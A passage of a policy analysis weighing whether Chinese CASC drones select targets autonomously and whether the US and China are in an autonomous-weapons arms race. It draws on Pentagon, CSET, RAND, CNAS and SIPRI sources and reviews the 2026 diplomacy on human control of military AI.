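CASC advertises automatic take-off and landing for the CH-4, and there is little reason to doubt this, since comparable American drones have had the feature for years. It requires good sensors and flight-control software, but no ability to interpret a battlefield.

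Drones of this class routinely follow waypoints that the crew enters beforehand. Navigating while satellite signals are jammed is much harder. The AI-assisted navigation that the Department of War examined might help with that, but the department found that the systems still generally relied on people.

Armed drones commonly carry target-tracking software, which can keep the camera on a moving vehicle once an operator has marked it. This spares the operator a tiring job, but the operator still chooses which vehicle to track.

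**Target selection.** No public evidence shows a CASC drone choosing a target in combat. The Department of War refers to fixed targets that operators program in advance. A drone that flies to such a target and attacks it without further instructions may look autonomous to an observer, but a person has selected the target, as with a cruise missile.

On the CH-4, the crew appears to make the decision to fire. The PLA's larger reconnaissance drones also depend on remote crews. The Department of Defense notes that many of them can operate through satellite links, which extend their range well beyond that of a direct radio link. An operator needs such a link to approve each shot from far away, but the link doesn't prove remote control, since an autonomous drone would also need one to send back pictures.

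Drones in a swarm can keep formation, share pictures and divide up a search area without authority to attack. So even a convincing demonstration of a swarm would leave open the most important question, which is whether the drones have that authority. Both editions of the Pentagon's report describe swarming as something Chinese companies are working on, and the more advanced manoeuvres as aspirations.

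The evidence also varies a good deal between aircraft.

| Drone | Observed | Claimed by the maker | What analysts can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-4 | Strikes by several countries, with crews at ground stations | Automatic take-off and landing | Semi-autonomous in the strikes on record |
| CH-5 | Test flights; much thinner public record of use | The CH-4's work with a heavier load | Probably similar control by a crew |
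| CH-7 | First flight announced in December 2025 | Detecting, identifying and monitoring important targets | Needs reliable automatic flight; no evidence that it selects targets to attack |
| FH-97A | Air-show displays; a similar drone in the 2025 parade | Scouts ahead, carries extra missiles and assists a fighter pilot | Would need considerable autonomy to do this well; no public evidence that it has it |

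The CH-7 could easily mislead people because it looks like a robot bomber and CASC originally presented it as a combat aircraft, though it is now a reconnaissance drone. A stealthy drone has reason to fly itself for long periods, since its radio transmissions could reveal its position, so it would not be surprising if the CH-7 were more automated than the CH-4. But a first flight mainly tests whether the aircraft is stable and controllable.

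The FH-97A needs autonomy more than any other drone in the table. A fighter pilot in combat can't fly a second jet by remote control, so the drone would have to hold its position, avoid collisions and react to threats with only brief orders. It could do all of that and still wait for the pilot's permission to fire. Feihong's description of the drone as an assistant to the pilot fits either that arrangement or one in which the pilot approves a type of target and the drone finds examples of it. Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone used in the second way could well count as an autonomous weapon.

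### Empty marketing or hidden software?

Sceptics can read this record as evidence that the drones are remotely controlled and merely labelled "intelligent". Feihong has a strong incentive to present its products as the intelligentization that the PLA's leaders want. Even the PLA seems to have had trouble getting honest accounts of what it was buying. In March 2024 He Weidong, then one of its most senior officers, promised to crack down on "fake combat capabilities", a phrase that the Department of Defense thinks may refer to corruption in weapons procurement. According to the Department of War, he also criticised poor-quality equipment and false reports to the military leadership. He has since been removed in the same purge. If suppliers misled officers who could inspect their products, air-show visitors have little reason to expect more accurate claims.

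The opposite reading is that outsiders are looking at the wrong evidence. Turning a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon might take recognition software, a list of permitted targets, a change to the rule that makes it wait for a command, and perhaps a better processor. The PLA would have good reason to keep such a change secret, and the Pentagon might keep any knowledge of it in the classified version of its report.

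Chip shortages are a weak argument against this. The Department of War reports that limited access to high-performance AI chips constrained China's AI sector in 2024, but this matters most for training and running large models. Software that recognises a few kinds of vehicle can run on much less powerful hardware. The department also describes well-established channels through which Chinese companies and universities pass AI research to the military.

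The sceptical reading is more convincing for exported CH-4s, because customers have used them for years and, as far as outsiders can see, have kept them under human control. It is weaker for the PLA's own aircraft, which foreigners rarely see in use, and weakest for small munitions such as the FH-901. For a CH-4 to attack without an operator, its software would have to find the target, aim the laser and release a missile. A munition that dives on its target has fewer steps to automate, and a crew facing heavy jamming would have an obvious reason to let it finish the attack alone.

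Better evidence would have to come from how the drones behave. An FH-901 that kept hunting moving vehicles after losing its radio link would be much more revealing than another model at an air show, though observers would still need to establish that no operator had locked it onto a target first. Wreckage could also help, because investigators who recovered the processor and its software might find a library of targets and perhaps the rule for attacking them.

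## Whether the evidence shows an arms race in autonomous weapons

The United States and China are each building drones and military AI partly because of what the other is doing, so "arms race" fairly describes some of their programmes. There is much less evidence of a race in weapons that choose their own targets, and hardly any of it concerns CASC.

### How to tell a race from parallel modernisation

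In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does. In 1909, for example, Britain decided to build eight large battleships instead of four, largely because it feared that Germany was building faster than it had announced.

Two rivals can also arm at the same time without racing. Both may buy drones because drones have become cheap and have worked well in Ukraine. Counting drones can't distinguish this from a race, so the useful evidence is about why each side buys them. Signs that suggest a race include planners citing the rival's programme as their reason, a budget jumping after the rival's announcement, or engineers designing a weapon to defeat a particular one on the other side. A race is less likely if countries outside the rivalry are buying the same things at the same pace, or if spending on them grows no faster than the rest of the military budget.

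An arms race in autonomous weapons also requires the two sides to compete over autonomy. A country that doubles its fleet of remotely piloted drones because its rival did so is in a race over drone numbers, not autonomy.

### The case for a race

Some Chinese researchers are responding directly to American projects. Fedasiuk and colleagues found several lines of research on jamming drones from two US swarm programmes. LOCUST was a Navy project to fire small drones from tubes in quick succession, and Gremlins aimed to launch drones from aircraft in flight and recover them. The Ground Force's 2020 order for "drone swarm targets" would also be a response to swarms if the army wanted to practise shooting them down. But jammers and practice targets are defences against autonomous weapons, so they are not evidence that China is building such weapons itself.

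There are also signs of copying. PLA writers treat the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a model for developing AI, according to Fedasiuk and colleagues. In June 2021 Chinese media reported that an AI system had beaten a top PLA pilot in a simulated dogfight, in a test resembling a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CASC's best example is Feihong's FH-97A. It looks a lot like the American XQ-58A Valkyrie and first appeared in public three years after the Valkyrie first flew. However, Turkey, which is not racing the United States, has also developed a jet-powered combat drone, so the FH-97A might have appeared without any rivalry.

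The clearest American case is Replicator, a Pentagon programme that Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. She wanted thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, citing China's advantage in mass, meaning "more ships, more missiles, more people". Such a stated reaction to a rival helps distinguish a race from parallel modernisation, but Hicks was reacting to the size of China's forces, not to Chinese autonomous weapons. If CASC contributed to her decision, it was probably through its missiles. The programme reportedly delivered only hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline.

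To show an arms race, one would also need evidence that China then built something because of Replicator. The FH-97A can't be that evidence, since Feihong displayed it the year before Hicks announced Replicator.

Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that a "security dilemma" was forming around AI. In a security dilemma, one country acts to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a contest. They blamed the speed of the technology, an unwillingness to adopt safety measures, and mistrust between the two governments. This is plausible, but their procurement records can't establish it, because a contract for a collision sensor doesn't show why the buyer wanted one.

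However, they describe how jamming could produce a race in autonomy specifically. The PLA plans to jam and blind American networks in a war, and it has to expect the United States to do the same. Fedasiuk and colleagues suggested that the PLA might respond by putting AI on the weapons themselves, so that they depend less on the network. Each side's jamming would then give the other a reason to remove the operator, even if commanders on both sides would rather keep one.

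### The case against

Paul Scharre of CNAS, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, disputed the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Political scientists usually reserve it for abnormally fast growth in two countries' military spending, driven by their rivalry rather than domestic causes. Scharre argued that military AI didn't meet this standard because spending on it was a small part of defence budgets and AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship.

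The Chinese figures available since then don't clearly overturn Scharre's argument. The value of the AI-related contracts that CSET counted rose by 12.5% between 2023 and 2024, while China's official defence budget rose by about 7%. That is hardly a surge, though secret contracts could completely change the comparison. Applying his spending test also requires current American figures, since his are from before Replicator.

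He disagreed with CSET less than it appears, because he also thought the two countries faced a security dilemma. He worried most that fear of falling behind would lead militaries to field AI before they had tested it properly. A country can do that without spending much, so a low budget is only limited reassurance.

The other evidence against a race is that Chinese experts doubt the PLA is anywhere near ready. For *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at other universities 12. The remaining 11 were by writers with other affiliations or none listed.

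Most of these authors thought the United States was ahead. They complained that some Chinese military data was still on paper, that China had little combat data for training weapons because it had not fought a war in over four decades, and that its exercises were too easy to make up for this. They also wrote that China's sensors fell short of the best foreign ones, that its communications couldn't carry enough video, and that it lacked common standards. They added that no one could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and several thought current AI couldn't reliably tell combatants from civilians.

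The study is good evidence against the claim that Chinese experts are uniformly confident or reckless about AI, but weaker evidence about the PLA's actual capabilities. Bresnick cautions that many of the authors had no access to secret programmes, that those who did couldn't write about them, and that censorship may have shaped what appeared. He also chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so it isn't surprising that they describe many. Six of the seven keyword pairs in the original search combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which would tend to find people who worry about escalation. The articles also predate most of the recent progress in AI.

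Two of the seven institutions that appear most often among this study's authors, the Shanghai Mechanical-Electronic Engineering Institute and the Xi'an Microelectronics Technology Institute, belong to CASC, although the study doesn't identify them as CASC institutes. The first designs air-defence missiles, and the second is part of the same electronics arm as Feihong. Each accounts for four author affiliations. The published counts don't connect institutions with opinions, so readers can't tell which of the complaints came from these two.

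A country that believes it is behind may not be less likely to race. Bresnick found that the authors generally favoured developing these weapons despite their fears, and that some wanted more autonomy because communications were unreliable. American officials worry that China is overtaking the United States, and if each country thinks it is losing, both have a strong reason to speed up.

### What RAND, CNAS and SIPRI argue about escalation

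Researchers at the three institutes mostly ask whether autonomy would make a war more likely or harder to stop, rather than whether there is an arms race. Their arguments are generally about China as a whole or types of weapon, and do not depend on CASC.

RAND's recent work is fairly cautious about treating AI as a cause of war. *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (Zachary Burdette and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI might change four military contests, including quantity against quality and hiding against finding. Autonomy could make large numbers of cheap weapons more valuable, but AI can also help an army deceive its enemy's sensors, so it doesn't simply favour whoever attacks first. Burdette and three colleagues later argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI probably won't cause the next big war. An earlier RAND study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*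 (Wong and colleagues, 2020), was more pessimistic. It describes a war game in which the United States, China and others had advanced autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. A war game can show how such escalation might happen, but it can't establish how likely it is.

Two CNAS reports from 2025 make recommendations that are in tension. *Averting AI Armageddon*, by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and colleagues, warned that AI could destabilise nuclear rivalry among the United States, China and Russia, and recommended talks and human control. *Countering the Swarm*, by Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell, warned that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces in a war over Taiwan and called for much stronger defences. Both reports could be right, but defences against hundreds of drones have to react very quickly, which is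 a reason to automate them.

The older CNAS papers are now useful mainly as a record of how the debate began. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) described PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for humans to make the decisions. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) reported that Chinese officials were themselves worried about an arms race. Its prominent example of an autonomous Chinese weapon was the Blowfish A2, a small helicopter drone made by the private company Ziyan, not by CASC.

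Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argued in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that AI outside the nuclear command system can also raise nuclear risks. If AI helped one country find another's missile launchers, for instance, the second might fear losing them and fire early, or build more. CASC, which makes China's intercontinental missiles and many of its satellites, may matter most to stability in this way, but a contest between satellites and missile launchers is not a race in autonomous weapons.

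SIPRI's 2017 study *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, is more relevant to CASC's drone business. They catalogued 381 systems with some autonomy and found that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets on their own. Most of the others that could do so were defensive, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The study is old, but it supports paying more attention to small munitions such as Feihong's FH-901 than to the more impressive aircraft.

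### Disagreement inside the PLA

PLA officers hold differing views on lethal autonomous weapons. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite three PLA researchers who responded in 2021 to reports that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked people in Libya without an operator. The three objected that such weapons lack moral responsibility and challenge international humanitarian law, though it is easier for an officer to criticise a Turkish weapon than a Chinese one. Fedasiuk and colleagues found similar worries in many other PLA articles and thought some of them sincere.

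Others expect war to become so fast that people without fully automated systems couldn't respond to an attack in time. The study's example is Liu Peng, a professor at a PLA university, but he is a rather weak one because his proposal concerns command software and keeps people involved. Liu wrote that most intelligent systems for combat decisions still had humans in the loop, and he wanted to add machine learning so that people and machines could correct each other's errors.

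The laboratories' work is more informative than either group's essays. Computer vision was the most active area of the PLA's published AI research, and the share of papers on recognising military targets was rising every year. Some reported accuracy above 80%, often on stationary objects seen from overhead. An error rate approaching one in five would be alarming in a weapon with no operator, though recognition software has improved a great deal since 2021. Fedasiuk and colleagues identified the Shenyang Institute of Automation and a target-recognition laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology, but not CASC, as apparently the key institutions driving Chinese work towards LAWS.

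### China's definition and a drone that can be recalled

In April 2018, China's delegation at the UN talks in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but did not propose banning their development. A Chinese position paper that year listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons systems, which are so demanding that few weapons anyone would want to buy could have all five.

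Suppose CASC builds a drone armed with missiles. An officer sends it to search an area, and it compares the vehicles it detects with a stored library of rocket launchers. When it finds a match, it fires without a person approving the strike. An operator can recall it at any time.

| China's criterion | The hypothetical drone | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Carries missiles | Yes |
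| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Chooses and fires alone, but an operator can step in | Probably not |
| Impossible to terminate once started | Returns when recalled | No |
| Indiscriminate: kills regardless of conditions, situation or target | Attacks only vehicles that match its library | No |
| Evolution: learns in use and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Engineers fix its software before the flight | No |

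The drone meets one criterion clearly. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, by contrast, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

China didn't specify in its paper whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, but readers usually take it that way. On that reading, the drone would fall outside the ban even without its recall button, because it would still discriminate between targets and wouldn't learn in flight. In a second paper, in 2022, China distinguished more explicitly between unacceptable weapons, which have the five characteristics, and acceptable ones, which remain under human control and which people can suspend at any time.

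Fedasiuk and colleagues call China's definition "extraordinarily narrow" and accuse Beijing of calling for a ban in public while preparing a legal defence for developing the weapons. They seem right about the effect, whatever the motive. China gives up almost nothing by renouncing a weapon that its commander can't stop and that attacks his own side, because he would have little use for it. But the American position is no stricter in practice. Washington classes the drone as autonomous, so the directive would put it through a senior review and require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon could then approve it. Beijing could permit the same drone by not classing it as a LAWS.

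### The diplomacy of 2026

The year's main UN talks ended in Geneva on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on limiting machines that kill without human control. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), and activists also blamed the United States. Since the parties haven't agreed on a definition of LAWS, China can keep using its own for at least two more years.

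Two days earlier, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

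China's written account is more general. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the state news agency's report, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. They attribute this to Xi alone and record no agreement about military decisions. The two governments had put more in writing after their September summit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. These could help if a drone did something its owner hadn't intended, but none of them limits what either side may build.

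Bessent's wording would probably allow CASC's hypothetical drone even if both governments signed it. One strike on a rocket launcher is hardly a "major military operation", and the officer who sent the drone out would count as a human being involved.
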